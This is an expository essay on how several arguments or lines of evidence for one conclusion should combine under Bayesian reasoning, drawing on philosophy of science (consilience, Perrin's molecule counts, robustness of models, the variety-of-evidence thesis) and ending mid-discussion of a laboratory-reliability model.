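# When several arguments for one conclusion should raise or lower confidence

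## How several arguments can bear on one conclusion

People often give more than one argument for a conclusion. A prosecutor, for example, may point to motive, opportunity and fingerprints. Working out how much each further argument should add to a listener's confidence takes both probability theory and some knowledge of the people involved, because the answer depends partly on where the arguments came from.

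Suppose an art dealer has believed for years that a painting is a forgery. When a colleague asks why, the dealer gives five reasons: the blue pigment looks too modern, the brushwork is stiff, the canvas has the wrong weave, the signature slopes oddly, and nobody knows who owned the painting before 1950.

On one reading this is a strong case, because if the painting were genuine, it would take quite a coincidence for five different things about it to mislead in the same direction. On the other reading, the dealer reached the verdict first, perhaps out of dislike for the seller, and then looked for faults. Most old paintings have something odd about them, and a person who looks long enough will find five oddities. The second case may involve what psychologists call rationalization, which is giving reasons for a conclusion one reached on other grounds, or confabulation, which is sincerely giving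 a false account of why one judged or acted as one did.

Both readings can be true. A dealer with bad motives can still be right about the pigment, and a laboratory can check that claim without considering the motives. But the motives affect how much weight a listener should give to the fact that there are five reasons.

### Odds and likelihood ratios

The arithmetic is easiest with odds. A probability of 20% is the same as odds of 1 to 4: one chance that the conclusion is true for every four that it is false. The strength of a piece of evidence is its likelihood ratio, which Fenton and Neil (2021), in *Calculating the Likelihood Ratio for Multiple Pieces of Evidence*, define as the probability of the evidence if the hypothesis is true divided by its probability if the hypothesis is false. Bayes' rule, the theorem that governs how evidence changes probabilities, then takes a very short form,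 which Arbital's *Bayes' rule* gives as:

prior odds × likelihood ratio = posterior odds

The prior odds are the odds before the evidence comes in, and the posterior odds are the odds afterwards.

Suppose the colleague starts with odds of 1 to 4 that the painting is a forgery, and that stiff brushwork turns up in 90% of forgeries and 30% of genuine pictures, which gives it a likelihood ratio of 3. The brushwork raises the odds to 3 to 4, or 43%. If the pigment and the canvas also have likelihood ratios of 3, and each counts separately, the odds rise to 9 to 4 (69%) and then to 27 to 4 (87%). Together the three arguments make forgery fairly probable, although none of them alone would have raised the odds past even.

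The second argument could instead be a critic's essay that repeats the dealer's remark about the brushwork, and the third an auction catalogue that quotes the essay. Someone who already knows about the brushwork, and knows how the essay and the catalogue came about, learns nothing more from either. Given the first argument, each has a likelihood ratio of 1, so the odds stay at 3 to 4, a probability of 43%. A listener who multiplied the odds by 3 for each of the three arguments would be 87% confident.

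The same rule covers the suspicious reading of the dealer's list. If the colleague hasn't examined the painting, the only evidence is that the dealer found five complaints. A dealer who could find five complaints about any painting would have found them whether or not this one was forged, so finding them has a likelihood ratio of about 1. Once the colleague gets the pigment tested, the test result has its own likelihood ratio, regardless of what result the dealer wanted.

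### Independent given what?

Multiplying likelihood ratios is legitimate only if the arguments are conditionally independent, meaning that once we know whether the conclusion is true, learning one argument's outcome doesn't change the probability of another's. This must hold both when the conclusion is true and when it is false. When judging whether a painting is forged, for example, stiff brushwork must not make modern pigment more or less likely, either among forgeries or among genuine paintings.

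When both conditions hold, all three marks appear together in 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.729 of forgeries and 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.027 of genuine paintings, a ratio of 27. Now suppose only one condition fails, because 30% of genuine paintings have been through the hands of one clumsy restorer, who stiffened the brushwork, touched up the blue and relined the canvas, while the other 70% show none of the marks. Each mark still appears in 30% of genuine paintings, so each argument taken alone looks as strong as before. But all three marks now appear together in 30% of genuine paintings, so the combined ratio drops from 27 to 2.43, and the probability of forgery from 87% to 38%. The restorer's work is a shared error, a fault that would make the arguments agree whether or not the conclusion is true.

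The result is different if the marks are dependent among forgeries instead. Suppose 90% of forgeries come from a single workshop whose products always have all three marks, the other forgeries have none, and the marks are again independent among genuine paintings. The combined ratio is then 0.9 divided by 0.027, a little over 33, so the agreement is slightly stronger evidence than independent arguments would have been. It therefore usually matters more whether the arguments are independent given that the conclusion is false than given that it is true. Lydia McGrew's *Evidential Diversity and the Negation of H* (2016) bases an account of varied evidence on this point, arguing that varied evidence is valuable because its items would depend on one another less than those of uniform evidence if the hypothesis were false.

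Arguments for the same conclusion need not be unconditionally independent. Good arguments for a truth tend to succeed together, because the truth of the conclusion makes each of them more likely to succeed. Arbital illustrates this with a bathtub of coins. Half the coins are fair, a third land heads 25% of the time, and a sixth land heads 75% of the time. Someone draws one coin and flips it repeatedly. The flips are independent given the type of coin, but not while the type is unknown. The chance of heads is about 46% on the first flip and about 52% on the second if the first lands heads, since the first head is some evidence that the coin favours heads. In the painting example, the chance of finding modern pigment rises from 42% to 56% after the brushwork turns out to be stiff.

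The philosopher L. Jonathan Cohen put the requirement into words in 1977, in a passage that Godden (2010), in *Corroborative Evidence*, quotes. Two premises support a conclusion better than one if each raises its probability separately and the second is unconnected with the first "unless through the truth of" the conclusion. Godden's illustration is a suspect's motive and opportunity. Together they count for much more than either alone, provided that nothing links them except the supposed crime. (Cohen's wording covers the link through truth. The restorer is a link through something else.)

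Godden thinks agreeing witnesses are a further case, because each new witness supports the fact and also gives reason to think the earlier witnesses more reliable than they had seemed. Other writers on evidence call this double counting, but Godden defends it. On the odds form, the critics have a point, at least when each witness's reliability is independent of the others'. Agreement does make each witness look more trustworthy, but only because it has made the fact more probable. Using that added trust to raise the fact's probability again would count the same agreement twice.

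Bayes' rule still works when conditional independence fails, but the arguments have to be taken in order. For each one, one asks how many times as probable its evidence is if the conclusion is true as if it is false, given the arguments already counted. In *The Existence of God*, the philosopher of religion Swinburne (2004) starts from the existence of a physical universe, adds that premise to the background evidence, then weighs the universe's orderliness against the enlarged background, and so on through the list. An argument that only restates an earlier one gets a ratio of 1. Later judgements become harder, however, because each must consider several things at once.

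### Convergent arguments, linked premises and chains

So far the dealer's reasons have been convergent arguments, which each support the same conclusion without needing the others. Reasons can also combine in two other ways, and the way they combine changes how we calculate confidence in the conclusion.

Premises are linked when they support the conclusion only jointly. Hitchcock (2014), in *The Linked-Convergent Distinction*, gives the example of an argument that there is no life on Mars: the planet's atmosphere is in a stable equilibrium, and it would not be if there were life there. The dealer's point about the pigment also has linked premises. The blue's arrival on the market in 1935 is no reason for suspicion without the further premise that the supposed painter died in 1920.

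In a chain, each step is a premise for the next. An argument that a painting is a forgery might have three steps: the sample came from the original paint and not from a later repair, the laboratory identified its pigment correctly, and that pigment was unavailable in the painter's lifetime. If each step has a probability of 0.8 given the ones before it, the probability that all three hold is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 0.51, much lower than for any one step. The painting could still be a forgery if a step fails, so 0.51 is not the probability of forgery.

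A forum post, *Arguments in parallel vs arguments in series*, uses terms from electrical circuits to distinguish two structures. Arguments in parallel are together at least as strong as the strongest of them, while arguments in series are at most as strong as the weakest. CNRS's *Convergent argumentation*, an entry in a dictionary of argumentation, contrasts a net with a chain. A net with one broken mesh still catches fish, at least the biggest ones. Adding a parallel argument can therefore raise the probability of the conclusion, while adding an uncertain step to a chain lowers the probability that the chain establishes it. When a speaker lists several points, the listener has to work out whether they are parallel arguments or steps in a chain.

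### What counts as one argument

All this assumes that we can tell where one argument stops and the next begins, and often we can't. Hitchcock discusses a case against capital punishment which says that the death penalty violates human rights codes, cannot be reversed after a wrongful conviction, deters no better than a long prison term, and is not needed to prevent a repeat of the crime. This could be one argument with four considerations or four separate arguments. He thinks there may be no correct way to divide the premises of a given argument, only more and less reasonable ways. He also sees little value in textbook tests, such as removing a premise and seeing whether the support collapses, because one must already have judged how strong the support is to apply them, and by then the classification is no longer useful.

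The philosopher John Pollock doubted that separate arguments add up. He held that a conclusion with several undefeated arguments is only as well justified as its strongest argument makes it, and that cases that seem to show otherwise, such as two witnesses who agree, are really single arguments with several premises. Marcin Selinger disagreed in 2014 and proposed a formula on a scale where ½ means neither acceptable nor unacceptable. Under this formula, two independent arguments that each give a conclusion ¾ together give it 7/8, while Pollock's rule leaves it at ¾. For comparison, if one starts from even odds and treats ¾ as a probability, each argument has a likelihood ratio of 3, and the two together give odds of 9 to 1, or 90%. Hitchcock regards the dispute as a conflict of intuitions that may have no resolution. It looks smaller in probabilistic terms, because the probability of the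 conclusion given both testimonies is the same whether they count as one argument or two.

One attempt at a principled way to count arguments uses Bayesian networks, diagrams in which arrows between variables show which probabilities depend directly on which. *Finding, Scoring and Explaining Arguments in Bayesian Networks* (2021) defines two arguments as independent when the product of their separate effects equals the effect of their union. They are approximately independent when the difference between these two values is within a chosen threshold, and one worked pair passes at a threshold of 0.03. An argument should be split if it divides into approximately independent parts, and otherwise counted as one. This criterion is good where a network exists, but the count depends on a threshold that somebody has to choose, and nobody has a network for most arguments in philosophy or politics.

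Arguments also sit awkwardly with the idea of evidence. The philosopher Pruss (2015), in *Counting up arguments*, points out that to discover a valid argument is to discover a necessary truth, namely that if the premises hold then so does the conclusion. Necessary truths should have had probability 1 all along, so it is hard to see how learning one could change anything. His way round this is a toy model. Each argument has one controversial premise. Before anyone finds the arguments, those premises and the conclusion are all independent of one another, and each has probability ½. Finding an argument for the conclusion means learning that its premise, if true, brings the conclusion with it. With m arguments for and n against, the probability of the conclusion comes out as

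2^m / (2^m + 2^n)

Three arguments against one give 0.8, and ten against two give 0.996.

The formula is Bayes' rule in odds form with a likelihood ratio of 2 for every argument. The ratio is 2 because the link "if the premise, then the conclusion" is certain to hold if the conclusion is true, but if the conclusion is false it holds only when the premise is also false, which is half the time. In general, a premise with probability p gives a ratio of 1/(1 − p). A premise with probability 2/3 therefore gives the ratio of 3 from the painting example, and one with probability 0.1 gives only about 1.1.

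Pruss acknowledges that the model assumes a lot, and says that a realistic version would need different priors and would have to allow for dependence among the premises. The assumptions call for caution because they produce a figure of 0.996 from premises that are each no more likely to be true than false. An advocate who presented one argument in two slightly different wordings, and got both counted, would double the odds without adding any evidence.

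### Leaky buckets

The best-known objection to adding up arguments comes from the philosophy of religion. In 1959, Alasdair MacIntyre wrote of the traditional proofs of God's existence that "three fallacious arguments are no better than one". Antony Flew quoted this with approval in 1966 and added the now well-known comparison that if one leaky bucket will not hold water, there is no reason to think ten will.

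Swinburne, who quotes both, replies first that the objection fails even for deductive arguments. "All students have long hair" and "Smith is a student" together entail that Smith has long hair, though neither does alone. His main reply concerns inductive arguments, which he sorts into two kinds. A correct P-inductive argument makes its conclusion more probable than not, while a correct C-inductive argument only makes it more probable than it was before. Suppose Smith has blood on his hands, stood to gain from Mrs Jones's death and was near the scene. None of these facts alone makes it probable that he murdered her, but together they may. Swinburne holds that most of the arguments for God's existence are C-inductive and that the question is whether all the arguments together are P-inductive. The pseudonymous blogger exapologist (2007), in *Philosophical Gerrymandering and Cumulative Case Arguments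 For Theism*, summarizes him as concluding that together they make God's existence slightly more probable than not.

Likelihood ratios show where each side is right. If an argument's premises are equally likely whether or not the conclusion is true, its ratio is 1, and ten such arguments still have a combined ratio of 1. Flew's buckets represent such arguments fairly. But an argument that fails as a proof can still have a ratio slightly above 1. Ten conditionally independent arguments with a ratio of 1.3 have a combined ratio of nearly 14, enough to raise prior odds of 1 to 4 to a probability of about 78%. Ten with a ratio of 1.1 raise it to only 39%. MacIntyre and Flew were therefore wrong to infer "gives it no support" from "does not prove the conclusion". But Swinburne's reply establishes only that weak arguments can add up. Whether these particular ones do depends on their actual ratios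 and on whether each keeps its ratio once the others are taken into account, which is what the two sides dispute.

Adding a bad argument can also weaken a case. CNRS gives the example of the great hunter who killed two deer, three wild boars and a rabbit, where the rabbit spoils the list. The effect may be merely rhetorical, but sometimes a sound inference supports it. *Arguments in parallel vs arguments in series* concedes that a speaker with three good examples out of five may deserve less trust than one with three out of three, because the two bad examples are evidence about the speaker's judgement. One reader replied with the example of lists of 100 arguments against evolution. Someone who reads five, finds them all terrible and stops has decent grounds for thinking that the compiler cannot tell good arguments from bad. That alone is not a reason to believe in evolution, which needs arguments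 of its own. But the bad arguments are some evidence against the compiler's conclusion if the compiler knew the subject well and put the best arguments first, because such a person would probably have had better ones to open with if the conclusion were true.

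## Why agreement between different methods supports a conclusion

Swinburne and his critics disagree partly about whether each argument keeps its likelihood ratio when combined with the others. Scientists often try to ensure that it does by reaching the same conclusion in different ways. If several methods support a false conclusion, they have all gone wrong. If they also work differently, they have gone wrong for different reasons but in the same direction, which would be quite a coincidence.

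Harris (2021), in *The epistemic value of independent lies*, gives an everyday version of this argument from coincidence. Someone steps on several bathroom scales from different manufacturers and suppliers, and they all show 300 pounds. Any one scale could be faulty, but we have no reason to think they all share the same fault.

Suppose each of three scales has a 10% chance of being faulty, and a faulty scale is equally likely to show any of 100 readings. The chance that all three are faulty and show the same reading is 0.1³ × 0.01², or one in ten million. The chance that all three work is about 73%. If each scale instead had only a lamp that lit up above 250 pounds, and a faulty lamp was on half the time, the chance that all three were faulty and agreed would be one in 4,000. Agreement on a precise figure is therefore much stronger evidence than agreement on a yes-or-no answer.

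In 1840, the Cambridge scholar William Whewell named this kind of support the "Consilience of Inductions". For Whewell, an induction is an inference from a class of facts to a general claim. *Whewell on Inductive Reasoning* quotes a passage in which he applied the name to cases where inductions from classes of facts "altogether different" have "jumped together". His example was Newton's theory of gravitation, which tied together several phenomena that had seemed separate. He knew of no case in which consilience had supported a hypothesis that later turned out to be false.

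Whewell argued in his *Novum Organon Renovatum* (1858) that a hypothesis gains some support when it correctly predicts more facts of the kind that suggested it, but much more when it explains facts of a different kind, which nobody had in mind when framing it. "No accident could give rise to such an extraordinary coincidence," he wrote, in a passage quoted in the mailing-list post *CONSILIENCE*. Someone can adjust a false hypothesis until it fits one class of facts, but that gives us no reason to expect it to fit another.

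He was too confident, because general relativity has since replaced Newton's theory, which is very accurate for most purposes but strictly false. Consilience can therefore show at best that a theory is close to the truth. Harris also cites the philosopher Deborah Mayo's point that agreement may rule out chance as the explanation without showing what the right explanation is.

### Perrin and the number of molecules

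Philosophers often illustrate such agreement with the example of atoms. Around 1900, some eminent scientists, including the chemist Wilhelm Ostwald, still regarded atoms as a convenient fiction. The French physicist Jean Perrin tried to settle the matter by measuring Avogadro's number, the number of molecules in a standard amount of a substance, such as 18 grams of water.

Several of the methods used Brownian motion, the ceaseless jiggling of tiny grains in a liquid. Albert Einstein showed in 1905 that if collisions with molecules cause the jiggling, the distance a grain travels depends on Avogadro's number, N:

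x² = RTt / (3πηaN)

Here x² is the average squared distance a grain moves in one direction in time t, R is the gas constant, T is the temperature, η is the viscosity of the liquid and a is the radius of the grain. Perrin could measure everything except N, so he followed grains under a microscope and calculated N as 6.88 × 10²³. He also counted grains at different heights in a still liquid. They thin out with height, as air does, at a rate that depends on N, and the counts gave N as 6.83 × 10²³.

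Other methods did not involve suspended grains. The viscosity of gases gave 6.2 × 10²³. Radium emits alpha particles, which become helium atoms, so physicists could count the particles, measure the volume of helium that built up, and work out how many atoms the gas contained. That gave 6.4 × 10²³. Other values came from the blue of the sky and the cloudiness of fluids near their critical point. Perrin's *Les Atomes* (1913) listed thirteen determinations, ranging from about 6.0 to 7.5 × 10²³. The modern value is 6.02 × 10²³.

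This agreement persuaded people because each method could easily have given a very different answer. Suppose that without molecules each calculation would still have produced some number, equally likely to fall in any of ten powers of ten. The chance that twelve further methods would land in the same power of ten as the first is then one in a trillion. Ostwald accepted atoms in 1909, before Perrin's full list appeared, citing the counting of gas ions and the match between Brownian motion and the molecular theory. The mathematician Henri Poincaré followed in 1912 and emphasized the agreement between quite different procedures. *Robustness and Independent Evidence* (Stegenga and Menon, 2017) quotes the philosopher Wesley Salmon, who later said that such agreement "would be miraculous" if matter did not consist of molecules and atoms.

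The list also shows why the variety of methods mattered. The four values from suspended grains, between 6.5 and 6.9 × 10²³, were all 8 to 15% too high. They may well share an error, perhaps in the estimated size of the grains. But a mistake about the grains could not explain why radium and helium gave nearly the same number.

### What the methods must not share

The philosopher William Wimsatt gave a general form of the argument in 1981, using the word "robust" for results that several means of detection agree on. Schupbach (2018), in *Robustness Analysis as Explanatory Reasoning*, sets out the calculation. Suppose n methods each have a probability p of giving a wrong result, and they fail independently. Their common result is wrong only if all of them fail, which has probability pⁿ. If p is 0.2, three methods all fail only 0.8% of the time. If each method gives the right verdict 80% of the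 time whether or not the conclusion is true, each favourable verdict has a likelihood ratio of 4, and three together have a ratio of 64.

All of this depends on the methods failing independently, and it is not obvious how to tell whether they do. A common answer is to look at how the methods work. The philosopher Ian Hacking argued that we can trust what we see through different kinds of microscope because they rely on "unrelated chunks of physics". Stegenga and Menon call methods ontically independent when they depend on different materials, assumptions or theories. They think ontic independence is the wrong condition, or at least not enough, and that we need conditional independence.

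People can easily overestimate ontic independence. In the 1950s and 1960s, for example, biologists reported a new structure inside bacteria, the mesosome. They saw it with both light and electron microscopes, after fixing the cells in several ways, and in several species. Most biologists now think that preparing the samples created it. Although the microscopes were different, the cells had all been through a shared preparation technique.

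A shared step can also make several results weaker evidence than they look, even when their conclusion is true. In 1944 Oswald Avery, Colin MacLeod and Maclyn McCarty correctly identified DNA as the substance that turns one type of pneumonia bacterium into another, and gave six kinds of evidence for this. These included the substance's chemical composition, its molecular weight, its absorption of ultraviolet light and the effects of various enzymes on it. Critics replied that all six relied on the same purified extract, which could have contained up to 5% protein that the tests of the day would have missed, and that this protein might be the real cause.

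Stegenga and Menon then describe a case in which the methods have nothing in common and their agreement still misleads. A murderer has left a blond hair and type A blood at the scene, and half the suspects come from La Jolla, California.

| | From La Jolla | From elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Blond hair | 60% | 40% |
| Type A blood | 60% | 40% |
| Both | 20% | 40% |

The hair alone raises the probability that the murderer comes from La Jolla from 50% to 60%, and so does the blood alone. Together they lower it to 33%. The tests for hair and blood share no important assumptions, so the drop comes from how the two traits are combined among the suspects. The example is admittedly contrived and isn't meant to suggest that such cases are common. But it shows that we can't judge independence by inspecting the equipment alone, because independence also depends on the hypothesis.

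The methods should differ in their doubtful assumptions, but they can safely share well-established ones. For example, two microscopes may both rely on wave optics, but this is not a likely source of error because nobody seriously doubts wave optics.

If pieces of evidence are conditionally independent, a further favourable piece always raises the probability of the hypothesis. Stegenga and Menon point out that many philosophers want more than this from robustness, since showing that something has become more probable falls far short of showing that it is real. Conditional independence is also hard to establish, because scientists rarely know all the relevant probabilities.

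### Removing rival explanations

Schupbach thinks that scientists often gain support from methods that are far from independent. The best example is the history of Brownian motion. In 1827 the botanist Robert Brown saw particles from the pollen of *Clarkia pulchella* moving in water. He ruled out currents and evaporation, then wondered whether the pollen's unusual size and shape might be responsible, but other pollens moved too. Another possible explanation was a sexual drive or vital force in living matter, but powdered minerals also moved, including a fragment of the Sphinx. Later physicists changed the liquid, the container and the lighting, and the motion persisted.

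Many of Brown's experiments were almost identical. If a vital force had been the cause, seeing one kind of pollen move would have made it much more likely that another kind would, so the results were not conditionally independent given that the molecular explanation was false. Brown still had good reason to run such similar experiments, because changing only the pollen was a good way to find out whether the pollen mattered.

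Schupbach explains why agreement between different methods supports a conclusion. When several methods have already produced the same result, the favoured hypothesis may explain this, but so may a rival, and someone who accepts one explanation no longer needs the other. The next step is to find a method that would almost certainly produce the result again if the favoured hypothesis were true, but almost certainly would not if the rival were true. If the result does appear, the rival is no longer a credible explanation of the agreement, and the favoured hypothesis becomes more probable.

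For rivals that can't both be true, the size of the gain is easy to calculate. Let h be the probability of the favoured hypothesis after the earlier results, c the probability of all the explanations that are neither it nor the rival, and q the probability of the new result if one of those other explanations is true. Once the new result has removed the rival, the probability of the favoured hypothesis is approximately

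h / (h + cq)

Suppose that after experiments on pollen, the probability of molecular collisions is 20%, of a vital force 50%, and of all other explanations 30%. Suppose also that the other explanations lead us to expect motion in powdered stone, so q is 1. Seeing the stone move rules out a vital force and raises the probability of molecular collisions to 0.2/0.5, or 40%. If a vital force had started at only 5%, and the other explanations at 75%, the same observation would have raised molecular collisions only to 21%. Another pollen experiment, whose result every explanation leads us to expect, would leave them at 20%. How much an experiment adds therefore depends on how plausible the rival was and how well the rival fit the earlier results.

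Some rivals are compatible with the favoured hypothesis. For instance, molecular collisions and a vital force could both be at work. Ruling out the vital force then also rules out some of the ways the collision hypothesis could be true. Schupbach argues that the favoured hypothesis usually still becomes more probable, because the earlier results now support it without a rival that could explain them just as well.

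Lehtinen, in *Inferential rules for confirmatory robustness*, objects to the requirement in Schupbach's proof that the favoured hypothesis make the new result almost certain. If we were already nearly sure that a change would make no difference, we could learn little by trying it. The objection is fair, particularly for models, but the basic idea does not need near certainty. In the example above, suppose the stone has a 70% chance of moving if collisions or one of the other explanations is correct, and a 10% chance if a vital force is. Seeing it move still raises the probability of collisions from 20% to 35%.

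Schupbach and Stegenga and Menon are less far apart than they may seem. Conditional independence is enough for agreement to add support, but it isn't necessary. When it fails, we can still weigh each result in the light of the earlier ones, as Swinburne does with the arguments for God's existence. Schupbach's account helps with this, because it tells us to look for the rivals that are still in play. (Whether more varied evidence always confirms more is a separate question, on which there are formal results.)

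### Agreement between idealized models

In many sciences, the methods that agree are models, which are simplified descriptions of a system that researchers use to derive results. All models contain false assumptions. In 1966, the biologist Richard Levins suggested dealing with this by studying the same problem with several models that make different simplifications but share a biological assumption. If the models give similar results, those results probably don't depend on the simplifications.

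The standard example is a model of predators and prey due to Alfred Lotka and Vito Volterra. If x is the number of prey and y the number of predators, then

dx/dt = αx − βxy

dy/dt = −γy + δxy

Prey multiply at rate α and predators die at rate γ, while β and δ govern how encounters between them affect each population. The populations are in equilibrium at γ/δ prey and α/β predators, which are also their average numbers over a cycle. A poison that kills both species in proportion to their numbers lowers α and raises γ, so on average there will be more prey and fewer predators. This result is known as the Volterra principle.

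The equations assume, unrealistically, that prey can't hide and that predators never get full. But the same result follows from models that drop these assumptions, and even from computer simulations that follow individual animals instead of whole populations. In all these models, more predators lead to fewer prey, and more prey lead to more predators.

Kuorikoski, Lehtinen and Marchionni defended this kind of reasoning in 2010. They distinguish a model's substantial assumptions, which describe the causal mechanism of interest, from its tractability assumptions, which only make the mathematics manageable. If a result survives changes to the tractability assumptions, they argue, we should be more confident that it comes from the mechanism. For example, some economic models of why industries cluster in cities assume that transport costs rise linearly with distance, while others assume that part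 of each shipment is lost on the way, like a melting iceberg. Both kinds of model predict clustering when transport is cheap enough and certain other conditions hold. Both assumptions are false, but there is no prior reason to think they distort the result in the same way.

In 2011 Jay Odenbaugh and Anna Alexandrova argued that robustness can't show that a model has captured a real causal mechanism, because changing some false assumptions always leaves others in place. They also argued that the models are rarely independent, because they use the same mathematical tools and modellers may choose assumptions that preserve the result they want. In one of their examples, a model of how forests change over time, the modeller checked whether the result depended on the assumption that new trees instantly replace dead ones, but left other false assumptions untested.

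Kuorikoski, Lehtinen and Marchionni (2012), in *Robustness analysis disclaimer*, reply that every model has false assumptions, so the first objection would rule out learning about mechanisms from any model. Confidence comes in degrees, and testing one assumption in the forest model justifies only a little of it. On biased choices, they argue that rival modellers have an incentive to show that a result is fragile. That may be true of well-known results in competitive fields, but the paper offers no data to support it, and the incentive does little to help when one team reports only the checks that came out well. They partly share the worry about common toolboxes. They also agree that robustness is no substitute for testing against data, and that it helps only when the substantial assumptions are reasonably realistic.

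Harris (2021) goes further and argues that the argument from coincidence does not carry over from instruments to models. If I weigh 300 pounds, my weight causes each scale to read 300, which explains why they agree. But a fact about foxes and rabbits does not cause an equation to have a particular solution, so even if the Volterra principle is true of real animals, we still need to explain why several models with different false assumptions all imply it.

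The independence that the 2010 defence relied on also fails. It required that, once we know whether a result holds in the world, deriving it from one model should not change how likely we think another model is to yield it. But the models share their substantial assumptions, so success with one is a reason to expect success with the next. Harris finds that a weaker version, which takes it as given that the mechanism produces the result, usually fails too. Models tend to share many of their simplifications. Where they differ, as when they use competing formulas for how fast predators catch prey, success with one formula may be a reason to think that it is adequate and the other is not.

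Lehtinen (2024), in *Derivational Robustness and Independence*, accepts much of this but denies that it defeats robustness. Lehtinen argues that the critics confuse whether robustness should increase our confidence with whether it should make us highly confident. An increase does not require independent models. If we suspect that a result depends on a false assumption, and then derive the result without that assumption, we learn that the assumption was not needed. High confidence requires much more, because every assumption in the models must be either true or shown not to matter.

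Suppose a modeller thinks there is a 40% chance that the mechanism is responsible for a result, a 30% chance that the straight-line transport cost is, and a 30% chance that some other false assumption is. Deriving the result with iceberg costs rules out the straight-line cost, which raises the probability for the mechanism to 0.4/0.7, or 57%. But if every model contains the other false assumption, trying more transport formulas will leave the probability at 57%.

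Lehtinen's distinction seems right, and it makes the disagreement smaller. It does not show that the gain is large in any particular field, because that depends on how seriously researchers had doubted the assumptions they removed. Fuller (2025), in *Tractability assumptions and derivational robustness, a match made in heaven?*, adds that tractability assumptions do not all raise the same concerns, so changing them cannot resolve every concern.

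In 2025 McLoone, Orzack and Sober argued that accounts of robustness have us update on tautologies, since whether a set of assumptions implies a result is a matter of logic. Pruss raised the same problem about discovering valid arguments. Lehtinen answers that real modellers don't know all the consequences of their assumptions, so a derivation can reasonably change their minds.

Finding that a result holds under different assumptions primarily changes researchers' view of the model. They still need data to learn about the world, but robustness can help connect that data to untested predictions. Suppose a family of climate models reproduces past temperatures and projects future ones, and researchers find, by changing the doubtful assumptions, that both results depend on the same core assumptions. The records of past temperatures then give some support to the projections.

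### When the models contradict one another

Schupbach holds that his account works as well for models as for experiments. The philosopher Eric Winsberg has applied it to climate models, using a simplified example about climate sensitivity, the eventual warming from a doubling of carbon dioxide. Suppose a simulation puts climate sensitivity above 2 °C. This result might be an artefact of how the simulation represents clouds, which are too small for its grid to resolve. If a simulation that treats clouds differently also gives more than 2 °C, that explanation looks less likely.

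Harris (2025), in *Robustness Reexamined*, argues that the account does not apply here. The real climate's sensitivity can't by itself explain what a simulation produces, so the favoured explanation has to be that sensitivity is above 2 °C and that both simulations are adequate for finding this out, and not by luck. But their assumptions about clouds are incompatible. If we think at most one of them can be adequate, this explanation has a probability of zero. If we think the difference between them is irrelevant, so that they are adequate or inadequate together, then we already expect them to agree, and no rival explanation predicts that they will disagree. Harris says that being unsure which of these is true doesn't help.

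Harris illustrates this with a murder investigation. In Room A, at most one person saw the crime, and the others can only guess or lie. In Room B, either everyone saw it or nobody did, and they have all committed to giving the same answer, so asking a second person is pointless. In Room A, two people who name the same suspect can't both be witnesses, so Schupbach's kind of explanation doesn't apply. But Harris points out that their agreement is still evidence if nobody has colluded, because the more people name the suspect, the more likely it is that one of them is the real witness.

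The case of the unsure investigator is less clear than Harris suggests. Someone who does not know which room this is can give some probability to a Room B full of honest witnesses, and some to a Room A in which the first speaker was guessing. A second matching answer favours the honest witnesses over the guesser, which looks like the kind of elimination Schupbach describes. But it also favours a Room B full of people repeating an agreed guess, so it need not make the suspect's guilt more probable. Harris's broader warning therefore still holds, because agreement that counts against one rival may strengthen another. Ryan O'Loughlin objects, more practically, that real climate models differ in so many ways at once that their agreement rarely isolates any particular rival.

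We can calculate how much agreement in Room A is worth. Suppose there are ten people, exactly one of whom is a truthful witness, and the rest guess at random among five suspects. If m people have spoken and all have named the same suspect, the likelihood ratio for that suspect's guilt is

1 + 5m / (10 − m)

One answer gives a ratio of about 1.6, five together give 6, and nine give 46. The early answers add little because the witness is probably still waiting to speak. Similarly, agreement between models supports a conclusion most when the models cover most of the plausible ways to represent the system and at least one of those ways is adequate. Climate scientists often can't tell how much of that range their models cover.

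### Naming the rival

Room A does not fit Schupbach's definition, but each new answer there still rules out the possibility that the person now speaking is the witness and would have named someone else. Stone grains ruled out the vital force, helium ruled out a mistake about the size of grains, and iceberg costs ruled out the straight line. This suggests testing any further argument, before giving it weight, by identifying which explanation of the earlier agreement it rules out and how plausible that explanation was.

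In the case of the suspect painting, the rival explanation was that a clumsy restorer had caused the oddities. A fourth oddity on the restored surface wouldn't weaken that explanation, but modern pigment in the lowest layer of paint, which no restorer had reached, would rule it out. If the colleague worries that the dealer would find fault with any painting, a sixth complaint from the dealer doesn't address that worry. A laboratory test that could have cleared the painting but didn't does address it, provided the dealer didn't order several tests and show only one.

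## Whether more varied evidence always confirms more

Suppose a laboratory has reported modern pigment in the suspect painting, and the colleague wants a second test, either from the same laboratory or from a different one. If both would report modern pigment, most people would expect the different laboratory's result to be stronger evidence. The variety-of-evidence thesis is the general claim that, other things equal, more varied evidence confirms a hypothesis more strongly. The philosopher Paul Horwich once called it an "undeniable element of scientific methodology", as quoted in *The variety of evidence thesis and its independence of degrees of independence* (Landes 2020).

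Philosophers have tried to prove that more varied evidence confirms more. John Earman and others measured variety by how little one piece of evidence raises the probability of the next. Claveau (2013), in *The Independence Condition in the Variety-of-Evidence Thesis*, points out that such a proof works if the hypothesis guarantees the evidence, because the results then support the hypothesis more the less probable they were beforehand. But few hypotheses guarantee their evidence. For example, even if a painting is a forgery, a laboratory may not find modern pigment in it, because the forger may have used none or the laboratory may miss it.

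Luc Bovens and Stephan Hartmann started from the ways a source can go wrong. They count two reports as varied if the reliability of one source gives no information about the reliability of the other. Hartmann and Bovens (2001), in *The Variety-of-Evidence Thesis and the Reliability of Instruments*, reported that the thesis that more varied evidence confirms more has exceptions under this definition. Bovens and Hartmann (2002) developed the model in more detail in *Bayesian Networks and the Problem of Unreliable Instruments*.

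### One laboratory or two

In the simplest version of the model, a laboratory is reliable with probability r. A reliable laboratory says yes if the painting is a forgery and no if it is genuine. An unreliable one says yes with probability a, whether or not the painting is a forgery.

Suppose one laboratory says yes twice. If the painting is a forgery, this happens when the laboratory is reliable, or when it is unreliable and happens to say yes both times, so the probability is r + (1 − r)a². If the painting is genuine, only the unreliable laboratory can say yes twice, which has probability (1 − r)a². The likelihood ratio is therefore

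(r + (1 − r)a²) / ((1 − r)a²)

With two separate laboratories, each says yes with probability r + (1 − r)a if the painting is a forgery and (1 − r)a if it is genuine. Their answers are conditionally independent, so the two likelihood ratios multiply:

((r + (1 − r)a) / ((1 − r)a))²

The table compares the two arrangements when an unreliable laboratory says yes 20% of the time.

| Chance that a laboratory is reliable | Source of the two yeses | Chance of two yeses if forged | Chance of two yeses if genuine | Likelihood ratio |
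|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | One laboratory | 52% | 2% | 26 |
| 50% | Two laboratories | 36% | 1% | 36 |
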